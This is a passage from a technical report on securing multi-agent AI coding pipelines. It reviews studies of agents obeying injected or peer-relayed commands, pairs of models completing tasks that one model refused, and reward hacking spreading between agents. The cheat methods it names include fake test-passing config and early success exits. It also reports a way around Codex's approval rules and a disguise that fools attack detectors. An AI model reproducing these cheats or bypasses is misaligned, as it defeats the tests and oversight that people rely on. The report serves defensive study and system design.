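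Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than people, but their experiment can't separate trust in a peer from the effect of a plainer request. The user and document versions of the message contained suspicious phrases, such as an order to run the command without asking for confirmation, while the peer agent passed on only the command. The receiving agent's instructions also said that other agents would call on it for specific operations.

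Restricting the receiving agent's tools helped in one case. When three of the models had only a tool for testing network connections, none ran the malware for a peer, because they passed only the network address to the tool. All three ran it when their tool was a file-search program that can also execute commands.

More recent work partly supports the finding. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models in September. When instructions reached an agent, it followed them in 46.2% of runs if they came from someone with no authority over the task, compared with 19.5% if they were injected text. The first category covers any sender without authority, whether or not the sender is an AI agent, so the result is not a direct replication.

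*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) studied a pair of models from two providers, in which GPT-5 divided up tasks and Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out the parts that involved operating a computer through its screen. Claude alone consistently refused 43 tasks when given the whole instruction, but the pair went ahead with them in all three runs. The proposed explanation is that the smaller subtasks hid the signs of danger. The researchers chose these tasks for this contrast, so the results do not show how common it is. A Claude model dividing up the tasks might have hidden the same signs.

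Dividing work can raise the risk in other ways. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) found that most multi-agent arrangements were more vulnerable than a single agent. Teams of specialists did better on ordinary tasks but were up to 3.8 times as vulnerable. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that delegation can also remove the information about where an instruction came from.

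Agents also pass on honest mistakes. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models another agent's answers to questions the models could answer correctly from their own evidence. These messages led the models to abandon 297 of 2,667 correct answers (11.1%), and the rate reached 32% for one combination of model and task. In 77 of 82 cases the researchers checked, the model had adopted the other agent's specific wrong answer. Messages also corrected many errors, so blocking every message would make the results worse.

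### How cheating spreads through shared work

A coding agent can cheat on a test by writing code that returns the expected answer without solving the problem. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how this cheating spreads, using 17 preregistered experiments with six main models and 20,111 agents. Each programming problem had one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions prohibited cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

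When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be "accepted" had a strong effect of its own. Among single agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions said this, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record whose instructions did not. Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then read the record still cheated, because the rejected code showed them a method that passed the faulty test.

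Cheating spread less to new problems when they were handled in fresh sessions. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a second problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but cheats can also arise and spread on their own. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems. The agents had solved 37 when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. A way to exploit the flaw spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the grader had marked the other 34 problems as solved too.

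### What changed when the models differed

None of the groups that Vaid describes combined live agents running on different models. Fourteen experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and the other three tested additional models separately. Every OpenAI model cheated more after seeing a cheat that had been accepted, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The choice of model therefore made a large difference, but these results do not show how a team of different models would behave.

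In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) combined models from different providers. They trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, in a way that led the models to cheat. They then gave other models code from these two as examples. The Qwen model usually added a settings file that made failed tests appear to pass, while the Gemma model usually ended the test program early with a success signal.

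The table shows how often the other models cheated after seeing ten examples.

| Receiving model | Examples from Qwen | Examples from Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, without the training | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Claude and Gemini were susceptible to the Qwen model's cheat even though they came from different providers, while the untrained Qwen model did not copy it despite sharing the same base model. Hu and colleagues suggest that some models avoid a cheat because of their safety training and others because they can't recognise or reproduce it. The cheat may have spread more easily because its settings file looked like a normal part of the test setup.

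GPT-5.5's low rate rose when its first attempt failed and it could try again with the error message. It then cheated in 24.9% of cases after seeing ten examples from Qwen. The ranking of vendors also changes between studies. A Claude model copied most often in this study, but another Claude model never copied in Vaid's experiments, so a company cannot assume that one vendor's models will always resist copying.

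Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat becomes more common as code passes from agent to agent. Suppose each agent sees k programs that passed the tests, and a small share x of them are cheats. The chance of seeing one cheat is about kx. If an agent that sees one copies it with probability θ, and agents solve the task honestly with probability u, then the share of cheats among the next set of passing programs is about:

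New share of cheats = (kθ/u) × x

Cheating grows if kθ/u is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With five examples (k = 5) and a 10% chance of copying (θ = 0.1), cheating grows when agents can solve fewer than half of the tasks honestly (u < 0.5). Adding a more capable model from any provider can slow the spread, because its honest solutions dilute the dishonest ones. Adding a model that copies more readily has the opposite effect.

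### Rules for settling disagreements

Contrast Security recommends that no product or feature reviewer be able to make the writing agent remove a security control. A team can rank security findings above others, list the controls that must survive each revision, or have a separate auditor look for deleted controls. The company does not report a rerun with any of these measures in place. Ranking findings and listing controls depend on the writing agent following its instructions. A check in the build pipeline that blocks the merge when a control disappears is stronger, and it works whichever vendor's agent made the edit.

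Galea Curmi and Wilde found that AI reviewers raise false alarms, so a person still needs the power to overrule security findings. Without that power, a rule that agents can never override them would fill the program with needless checks.

Pipelines also need a limit on the number of review rounds. Contrast Security suggests calling in a person if reviewers still disagree after two or three. A pipeline that reaches the limit should leave the change unmerged instead of accepting the latest version. The last step before a merge should be a review, so that no edit is merged unchecked.

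Another agent can settle some disputes about facts. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities and review one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent then decided which findings were new and valid. Other disputes, such as whether an endpoint should require an administrator's login, depend on what the company wants. The person responsible for the product's security should decide these and add the answers to the specification. Reviewing the specification before coding starts can settle such questions earlier.

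Teams can also change what agents see. Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and sending warnings before it is marked. After an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already marked it as accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

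In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a separate reviewing agent blocked most cheats, but the strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the tests had passed. A team can therefore ask the reviewer for a verdict before showing it the test results.

### Labels and the authority behind them

Evidence is mixed on whether labelling each message with its origin stops agents from trusting the wrong source. Gong and colleagues attributed the same message to a teammate, to an unverified tool, or to no source at all, and found no clear difference in how often it overrode a correct answer. Telling the model to prioritize its own evidence did not help either.

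*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that the supposed author does matter. Three open models gave more weight to a response when it appeared to be their own earlier work than when it appeared to be a peer's. The two results are compatible, because a model may favour its own work without distinguishing between a teammate and a tool. Together, they suggest that a label such as "from provider B's reviewer" will not reliably make an agent more careful.

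Labels are more useful to a program that enforces rules. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests for restricted actions, such as payments, that lacked valid approval. Nvidia's Nemotron tried to carry out 52.1% of them and Meta's Llama 54.2%. None of these attempts succeeded, because the tool checked for signed approval before acting.

In another test by Zhu and colleagues, a false claim passed the check when a compromised signer had approved it with a valid signature. Requiring approval from two of three independent signers forces an attacker to compromise two of them, but this protection disappears if the signers share credentials. Two reviewers from different providers that post approvals through the same GitHub account would therefore count as one signer.

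A label should also record what the reviewer checked. In a case from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), one agent added a rule to a shared memory file that agents should skip permission checks for system folders. A second agent confirmed the rule's wording and position but did not assess whether it was safe. If the pipeline had recorded this check only as "verified", later agents could have mistaken it for a security approval. *PCM* (2026) proposes attaching evidence to such claims. A service outside the agent's control would record the agent's tool calls and sign its messages, so a reviewer that reported running a security test would have to include the record of that test.

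## Detecting compromised agents across different models: a six-model experiment

Reviews and signed approvals check individual changes and requests. A company can also monitor an agent's whole session for signs that someone has compromised it, such as the agent reading far more files than its task needs. It can do this with a detector, a program that learns from recorded sessions to tell normal from compromised behaviour. If all the recordings come from one provider's model, the detector may not work on an agent that uses another provider's model.

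The claim that detectors of compromised agents work poorly on models they weren't trained on comes mainly from a November 2025 study of six models. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, found that detectors trained on one model were right 92.7% of the time on that model but only 49.2% on the others, about the same as random guessing.

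### How the experiment worked

Sanna used 100 tasks from AgentBench, a public collection of tests for agents. The tasks covered web research, data analysis, coding and planning. The agents used six models through OpenRouter: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek Chat V3.1. Each run produced a trace, a log of the agent's steps. Half of the 1,198 traces came from normal runs and half from compromised ones.

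The compromises were simulated backdoors, hidden behaviours that start only when a trigger appears. For some traces, Sanna added three to five malicious examples to the agent's instructions. If a request then contained a word such as "confidential", the agent collected data files and summarised them in its answer. Sanna calls this data poisoning, although it changed only the instructions, not any model's training. For other traces, Sanna replaced the agent's tools for reading files, web pages and databases with versions that also copied the data to a simulated outside server.

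A program turned each trace into 51 numbers, called features.

| Type of feature | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 10 | Length of steps, delays between them |
| Sequence | 15 | Repeated actions, loops |
| Tool use | 12 | Files read, variety of tools |
| Data flow | 14 | Size of inputs and outputs |

For each model, Sanna trained a detector on 160 traces and kept about 40 for testing. Each detector was a random forest, which combines the results of many simple decision trees. Sanna tested all six detectors on all six models, for 36 combinations, and then tried three ways of using data from every model.

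| Detector | Accuracy on models in its training data | Accuracy on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one model | 92.7% | 49.2% |
| Majority vote of the six single-model detectors | 62.8% | Not tested |
| Trained on all six models (pooled) | 89.8% | Not tested |
| Trained on all six and told which model it is watching | 90.6% | Not tested |

Detectors tested on the same model they were trained on scored between 82% for GPT-5.1 and 100% for Llama 4. The best result on a different model was 54%, from a detector trained on GPT-OSS and tested on GPT-5.1, another OpenAI model. The majority vote did badly because five of the six detectors voting on any trace had been trained on a different model.

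### Pooled training closes most of the gap

Sanna recommends telling the detector which model it is monitoring, but this adds only 0.8 percentage points to the 89.8% that pooled training reaches alone. The six test sets contain about 240 traces altogether, so the gain is about two traces. In a test of this size, chance alone could move either figure by almost four points. Sanna's significance test compared the recommended detector with the majority vote, not with pooled training.

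The results therefore support training a detector on every model a company uses, but they do not show that the detector also needs the model's name. This matters in practice because a gateway can hide which model answered.

The experiment also does not show how well a pooled detector would work on a new model. Sanna could have measured this by training the detector on traces from five models and testing it on the sixth. Sanna advises companies to collect at least 100 traces from a new model before deploying it, but gives no accuracy figure for a pooled detector that has not been trained on those traces.

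### Other explanations for the drop

The detectors may have found some difference between normal and compromised traces despite their 49.2% accuracy. Half of the test traces were compromised, so a detector that raised an alert on every trace from an unfamiliar model would be 50% accurate. If it still gave compromised traces higher scores than normal ones, a higher alert threshold could fix it. Sanna reports only accuracy for these tests, which is not enough to tell a bad threshold from a detector that has learned nothing useful.

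Sanna attributes the drop mainly to timing. Five of the ten timing features varied strongly between models, compared with three of the other 41 features. But Sanna acknowledges that the timing features may reflect hardware or network delays more than the models themselves, because the models ran on different companies' servers. If so, a detector that relies on these features could fail on a familiar model after its provider moves it to faster servers. Sanna doesn't report running the detectors without the timing features, which would have tested whether those features caused the drop.

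Sanna also concludes that the sequence of an agent's actions stays stable across models. However, the four most stable features, two of which describe sequences, had a variation of exactly 0.000. Six different models are unlikely to produce identical averages by chance. The features were probably constant, perhaps because the program never recorded them properly, in which case they cannot help a detector.

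The simulated compromises were probably easier to detect than real ones. Sanna checked that each compromised trace differed noticeably from normal traces in at least two features, which rules out the subtlest attacks, and no attacker tried to avoid detection. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a simple disguise on their own detectors by adding 1,200 characters to the text that attackers had planted in tool outputs. The share of attacks found fell from 77% to 3% for one detector and from 68% to zero for another, though the researchers did not check whether the longer text would still hijack an agent.

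Some of Sanna's figures are also hard to reconcile:

- Agents with malicious examples in their instructions read 12.3 files on average, compared with 2.1 in normal runs. Yet the strongest feature for any model had an effect size of only 0.33, which is small. Both can be true only if the number of files varied enormously from run to run.
- The average error rates for the recommended detector, 7.0% on compromised traces and 7.1% on normal ones, imply an accuracy of about 93%, not 90.6%.
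- Each model had about 20 compromised test traces, so the share detected could change only in steps of about five points. Sanna reports 92.5% for Claude.

These discrepancies are small next to a gap of 43 points, but they make comparisons between similar results, such as 89.8% and 90.6%, unreliable.

### Why most alerts would be false

Half of Sanna's traces were compromised, but in a real company compromised sessions should be rare. Sanna gives the example of a company with 10,000 agent sessions a day, of which 1% are compromised. The detector catches 93% of compromised sessions, a measure called recall, and wrongly flags 7.1% of normal ones:

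- Of the 100 compromised sessions, it flags 93 and misses 7.
- Of the 9,900 normal sessions, it flags about 703.

The company receives about 796 alerts, of which 93, or roughly 12%, are real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the staff need 66 hours a day. The general formula is:

Share of alerts that are real = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of sessions that are compromised, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate. In Sanna's test, π was 50% and about 93% of alerts were correct. With the same detector, that share falls to 12% when π is 1%, and to just over 1% when one session in 1,000 is compromised.

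The share of alerts that are real may be lower than 12%. If Sanna's accuracy of 90.6% is correct and the recall is 93%, the false-alarm rate must be 11.8%. The company would then receive about 1,170 false alerts a day, and only 7% of alerts would be real.

For half of the alerts to be real when 1% of sessions are compromised, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.9%. Sanna's test included only about 120 normal traces, too few to demonstrate such a low rate. Even if the detector had flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly have been as high as 2.5%, according to a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of error-free tests. By the same rule, a vendor needs about 3,000 normal sessions without a false alarm to support a claim of a rate below 0.1%.

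Security researchers have known about this problem at least since Axelsson described it for intrusion detection in 2000, but tests of agent monitoring often overlook it. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations, not including Sanna's, in which 16% to 86% of the test samples were attacks or other anomalies. None of the evaluations varied this share.

Abbasi and colleagues then tested one of their own detectors, which had an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen normal session, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of this detector's alerts were real. That share rose to 11.7% when all the other sessions were ordinary, and fell to 3.9% when they were all harmless but hard to tell from attacks. Software projects have many sessions of the second kind. For example,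 an agent updating passwords across a whole repository may look much like one stealing them.

Varied inputs can cause even more false alarms. A detector described in *Grading the Graders* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.82 in its initial test, but flagged 92% of harmless responses when the inputs were realistically diverse. Comparing each response only with earlier responses to the same test prompt reduced that rate to 30%.

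Sanna suggests alerting only when the detector is highly confident and having a person check each alert before anyone acts on it. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but lets more compromised agents through.

### Later tests on several models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Sanna's experiment. The journal version of Sanna's paper, from December 2025, reports the same results, and its traces are available only on request. Studies in 2026 tested related detectors on several models, and two of them measured a much smaller loss on unfamiliar models.

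In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) predicted which customer-service agents would fail their tasks, based largely on the order of their actions. The agents used four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The detector's average AUROC was 0.877 when tested on the same model it was trained on and 0.786 when tested on a different one. Some pairs of training and test models scored much lower, down to 0.54.

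Cho and colleagues also mapped each model's action sequences. On average, one model's map covered 96% to 99% of the steps that other models took on the same tasks. This supports the idea that action sequences stay similar across models more firmly than Sanna's constant features do. Cho and colleagues attribute the similarity to the agents' shared tools, tasks and instructions.

*OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on a model left out of its training, which Sanna's study did not do. The researchers collected 31,264 runs of one agent client, OpenClaw, with six models. They trained the detector to spot unreliable behaviour, such as ignoring an error and continuing with riskier actions. Its F1 score on GPT-OSS 20B was 0.793 when the training data included runs with that model and 0.767 when it did not. Training on five models may therefore prepare a detector for a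 sixth better than training on one does, though GPT-OSS 20B was the only model the researchers left out.

Both studies looked for mistakes, but a detector that recognises mistakes may miss an attack. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) studied a deliberate compromise in agents running on five open models. Each compromised tool added a piece of an encrypted program to its output, and another program assembled the pieces after the agents had finished.

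Their detector flagged 99.5% of successful attacks and raised false alarms on about 1% of runs without any of these pieces. But it relied heavily on the length and randomness of the encrypted text. When the researchers removed those clues, the detector flagged attacks later and was much harder to transfer to a different set of tools. Existing general-purpose monitors could not separate attacked runs from safe ones.

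Detectors can also fail when the tools and tasks change. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on one collection of attacks and tested them on another, and all performed about as well as guessing, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One of these designs had reached an AUROC of 0.996 when trained and tested on the second collection. It had partly learned accidental features of the data, such as five fixed phrases that appeared in almost every attack. The two collections also differed in their models, tools and tasks, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered most.

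A detector that works on Claude and GPT inside the same client may still fail when Claude runs in Claude Code and GPT runs in Codex, because the two clients have different tools. None of these studies tested that combination.

### Monitors that need no training

A company can avoid training a detector by using a language model to judge each action. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, checks whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on the second collection, where all the trained detectors had failed to transfer.

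Most alerts would still be false alarms. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 9.6% of alerts would be real with Meta's Llama 3.3 as the judge. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, 32% would be real on the same collection but only about 5% on the other, so local testing was still necessary with either judge.

Judges can also be inaccurate at detecting ordinary failures. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, asked five models to find customer-service agents that had falsely reported success. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, because they tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success. Simple trained detectors reached 0.83 on new tasks. In *OpenClawBench*, GPT-5.4 without fine-tuning flagged 41.6% of runs, although only 14.8% had been labelled unreliable. The fine-tuned detector found the same share of the unreliable runs while flagging only 18.2% of all runs.

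### What to ask of a monitoring product

#### Which agents did the vendor test?

A buyer should ask for separate results for each model, version and agent client it uses, because averages can hide weak spots. The recommended detector in Sanna's study caught 93% of compromised traces on average, but only 85% on GPT-5.1. A result on a model that the vendor left out of the detector's training is also useful, because it indicates how much protection the buyer would have on the day it adopts a new model.

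When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools from one detector, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. A product trained on common tools could also raise more false alarms when it encounters a company's internal deployment commands.

If the product uses a language model as its judge, the buyer should ask which one. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), monitors missed from under 10% to about 70% of misbehaviour, depending on the model. For products that screen text for prompt injection, the test should use tool outputs. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared fifteen such products and found that their success depended on whether their training data had the same form as the text they had to screen.

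#### How many alerts would be real?

Accuracy on a balanced test is a poor guide to a product's usefulness. The vendor should state the recall and the false-alarm rate separately, along with the number of normal sessions tested. The buyer can then put its own estimate of π into the formula and also try a lower one, since nobody knows how often agents are compromised.

The buyer can also run the product for a few weeks without acting on its alerts. If compromises are rare, nearly all the alerts will be false, so the share of sessions flagged is a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. To measure recall, the buyer can plant simulated compromises in test projects run with each of its agents. Both tests require comparable logs from every vendor's client.

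#### What happens after a model update?

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that providers can change a hosted model without changing the name or address that customers use. Such changes can have large effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

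Sanna recommends retraining detectors every quarter and immediately after a major update, but did not measure how much accuracy detectors lose after an update. At the suggested 200 traces per model, half of them compromised, a company with four models needs 800 traces at first and 200 more each time one of the models changes. The buyer should ask who produces these traces and how long retraining takes.

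*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule. When an agent's model is updated, the company would suspend the agent, discard the monitor's record of its normal behaviour and build a new record before the agent resumed work. This is reasonable for an agent that can deploy code or delete data. For a coding assistant with few permissions, frequent suspensions might do more harm than they prevent.

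A less disruptive method is to keep a fixed set of test tasks, some normal and some compromised, and rerun them when the model changes. If a provider offers dated versions of its model, the company can run the tasks on a new version before switching to it. If the provider updates the model without notice, the company has to run them on a schedule.

If the detector does worse, adjusting the alert threshold may not be enough. After moving detectors to unfamiliar tools, Abbasi and colleagues reset the threshold to return the number of alerts to its earlier level, but one detector then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks. A product that adjusts its threshold automatically could therefore look normal on a dashboard while missing most compromised agents.

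## Permissions, provenance and logs that work across vendors

Detectors and AI reviewers work better on some models than on others, but permissions in the repository, the build pipeline and the cloud account apply whichever model an agent uses. To set these permissions well, a company has to know what each agent can do through other agents as well as by itself. Yang and colleagues point out that the harm an attack can do depends on which agents the attacker can reach and how much authority the attacker can gain through each one.

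### Finding indirect authority

A company can work this out with a diagram:

1. List the permissions of each agent. Include the build pipeline, which has its own credentials and runs code that agents write.
2. Draw an arrow from X to Y whenever X can write something that Y reads or runs.
3. Follow the arrows from X as far as they go, and add up the permissions of everything they reach.

If P(X) is the set of permissions that X holds, the result is:

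Total authority of X = P(X) ∪ P(Y) for every Y that the arrows reach from X

In the earlier example with four providers, the main arrows are:

| From | To | What crosses |
|---|---|---|
| A, coding assistant | Build pipeline | Code and build scripts |
| A | B, reviewer | Code and pull-request text |
| A | C, scanner | Code and package lists |
| A | D, deployment agent | Deployment files, after a merge |
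| B | A | Review comments |
| B | D | Review results |
| C | D | Scan results |
| Build pipeline | D | Build artefacts and logs |

A's agent can push code but has no cloud credentials. It can reach D's agent, which has them, through merged deployment files, the build pipeline, B or C. A's total authority therefore includes publishing packages, approving changes and altering production. A stranger who files an issue that A reads has the same indirect reach.

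*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* describes build pipelines as "privilege amplification" because a sandboxed agent can start jobs that hold production credentials.

Some arrows in the diagram represent greater risks than others, but the diagram shows only what is possible and not how likely it is. The build pipeline runs A's scripts automatically, while an instruction hidden in B's review works only if D's model follows it. The diagram also has to include forgotten credentials, such as the token in an unrelated file that gave the coding agent at PocketOS direct access to production.

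### Removing one arrow at a time

The company can then remove each arrow in turn and check whether A still reaches production.

| Arrow removed | Control | Does A still reach production? |
|---|---|---|
| A to build pipeline | Builds of A's branch wait for a person's approval | Yes, through merged files, B or C |
| A to D | Deployment files are in a repository that A cannot change | Yes, through the build pipeline, B or C |
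| B to D | D receives only "approved" or "rejected", not B's text | Yes, through merged files, the build pipeline or C |
| C to D | D receives only "pass" or "fail" | Yes, through merged files, the build pipeline or B |
| Build pipeline to D | D cannot read build output, and a simple program installs artefacts | Yes, through merged files, B or C, and in the artefacts themselves |
| D to cloud account | D writes a plan, and a separate program carries it out after a person approves | Only if a person approves the plan |

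Only the last control affects all four routes, because they all end at D. The company could instead control each route into D by requiring a person to approve merges and branch builds and by limiting B and C to fixed values. This takes more work but catches bad changes earlier.

Neither approach cuts A off completely, and neither should, because A's code is meant to run in production. The aim is for every route to have a check that A cannot pass by itself.

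A diagram drawn in advance does not show which route a particular command took. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that draws the diagram while the agents work. In its example, a text message contains an instruction for one agent to ask another to uninstall an app. The system records the link between the two agents before the second tries to act. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends checking two diagrams at every tool call, one showing who delegated authority to whom and the other showing where the content behind the request came from.

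*Conflux* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which an action may use only the permissions shared by everyone who influenced it. If a stranger's issue led D to change a firewall, the change would fail because the stranger lacks permission to make it. Applied to a whole pipeline, the rule could also block a genuine fix for a bug that a stranger reported, unless a person's approval could override it. The paper's safety proof assumes an accurate record of who influenced each action. Its tests, on a standard set of agent tasks, covered only actions that read data.

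### Controls that look stronger than they are

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured what three agent clients could do in 13 configurations. It listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file, and found the smallest groups of participants that could cause each one. A participant could be the agent, the user or a reviewing model.

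| Configuration | Possible outcomes, out of 599 | Outcomes that need a second participant |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 597 | 279 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 0 |
| OpenCode, build or plan mode | 537 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 473 |
| Gemini CLI, approving calls automatically | 552 | 7 |
| The same, with a reviewing model | 552 | 541 |
| Gemini CLI, plan mode | 76 | 7 |

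Codex's full-access mode added only two possible outcomes, but it let the agent bring about every possible outcome on its own. OpenCode's plan mode blocked the file-editing tool but left the shell available, so the agent could still make the same changes. Gemini CLI's plan mode removed the shell, which eliminated most of the outcomes.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a control matters only if it removes a route or requires another participant. Adding an agent may do neither. Codex's helper agents had the same permissions as the agent that started them, so they added ways to act but no check. In the example pipeline, letting B push code would have the same effect.

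The study also found a way around Codex's approval rules. An agent could start an approved shell and then send it a delete command, which Codex did not check. The sandbox still protected files outside the project. Limits on what an agent can reach may therefore hold even when checks on individual commands fail.

These results apply to particular versions of each product, tested separately. They also count every reviewer as a full participant, even one who approves everything, so they do not show how many attacks each mode would stop.

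### An inventory of agents

A company can draw its diagram only if it knows which agents it has. An inventory should list each agent's client and model, with their versions, its credentials and a named owner who can switch it off. It should also list the configuration files. As *Scanning the Harness* (2026) explains, these files determine which instructions an agent receives, which tools it can start and which permissions it requests. They do not show the permissions an agent actually has, because those also depend on the client and how the company has set it up.

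Microsoft's Agent 365, a service for managing agents, can find agents on employees' computers and in the cloud. According to Collab365's *Microsoft adds network controls for Copilot Studio agents*, it can also import lists of agents from Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, though this feature is still in preview. RCPmag's *Microsoft announces general availability of Copilot Cowork* (2026) reported that a separate Microsoft tool, also in preview, sends agents' identities to Sentinel, the company's security monitoring product.

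The inventory should include each model's data terms. When GitHub (2026) added Claude Fable 5.2 to Copilot in November, the model required data retention by default and stayed off for business customers until an administrator enabled it. A model's exact version can be harder to record. GitHub's *About third-party coding agents* describes an "Auto" option that chooses the model automatically. When this option is used, the inventory can list only the models that GitHub might choose.

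### A separate identity for each agent

If several agents use one developer's login, the logs show only the developer, and blocking one agent means blocking all of them. On GitHub, Claude and Codex each act through a separate GitHub App, a software account with its own permissions. The audit log shows what each app does, but neither app appears in the customer's list of installed apps, so an administrator who relies on that list will miss both agents.

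GitHub attributes each action to both the agent and the person who started it, and revokes the Copilot coding agent's GitHub token when a session ends. An agent on a developer's laptop normally uses the developer's own login, so the company has to create a separate account for it.

Agents can also work without holding their model provider's key. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes workflows in which Claude, Codex or Copilot runs in an isolated container with restricted internet access. A proxy outside the container handles requests to the model, which keeps the key away from the agent. This closes a gap in the split-job design for sorting issues, where the job that reads the issue could still leak its key. *GitInject* (2026) supports this focus on the system around the agent, attributing the success or failure of real attacks partly to the sandbox, the network rules, how the job stores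 credentials and its GitHub token's permissions.

### Approval by someone other than the author

Branch protection is a set of repository rules that a change must satisfy before it is merged. GitHub prevents its Copilot coding agent from committing directly to the default branch, so the agent has to open a pull request. By default, a person must also approve build jobs on that pull request before they run, which controls the connection from A to the build pipeline. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to switch off this approval to get test results faster, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

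A rule requiring approval from "someone other than the author" needs to define who the author is when an agent writes the code. If the agent's account opened the pull request, the developer who requested the work might count as an independent reviewer. GitHub advises companies to treat that developer as a co-author, so the approval should come from someone else. A company that wants human approval also has to ensure that an agent's approval does not satisfy the rule.

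Approvals should expire when the code changes. Tenki, which sells an AI code reviewer, warns that agents often push small corrections after a review. Unless the repository cancels old approvals, the pipeline may merge a later version than the one the reviewer approved.

GitHub also recommends requiring human review for changes to AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and the files that list MCP servers. One repository rule can then protect several vendors' instructions, but it doesn't stop agents that share a working folder from changing each other's instructions there.

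### Signed build records

Approval of the source code does not show that D's agent will install a program built from that code. A signed build record can provide this link. Two open standards cover such records:

- **in-toto** defines signed statements about software. A statement identifies a file by its hash and attaches a claim, such as how someone built or tested it. A project's owner can also sign a list of required steps and who may perform each one. A checking program then confirms that the right party signed each step and that the files leaving one step match those entering the next.
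- **SLSA**, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, defines what a build record should contain and how far others can trust it. The record names the build service, the source code and the settings used.

SLSA has three main levels for builds. Level 1 requires a record of how the software was built. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign that record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build's own steps. Protecting the key matters in a pipeline where A can edit build scripts, because a script that could reach the key could sign a false record.

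GitHub Actions can create SLSA records in the in-toto format, and GitHub's command-line tool can check them. Before installing an artefact, D's side of the pipeline should check that its hash matches the record, that the expected workflow built it and that the code came from the protected branch. A simple program should run these checks and reject any artefact that fails, so that D's model cannot make exceptions.

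An installer that required a signed build record would have rejected the malicious Nx packages, which had none. But a build record cannot show that the source code is safe. If the attacker had got the same malware approved and merged, the real pipeline would have built it and signed an accurate record.

A standard build record also does not identify which agent wrote the code. In March 2026, GitHub added links from commits to agent sessions (Vazquez-Elsayed, 2026, *Audit AI Agent Behavior in CI with Session Traces*). An investigator can therefore trace a running program to its build record, then to the commit, and then to the session that produced the commit. For an agent outside GitHub, the company has to save the session's identifier with the commit.

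### A common log format

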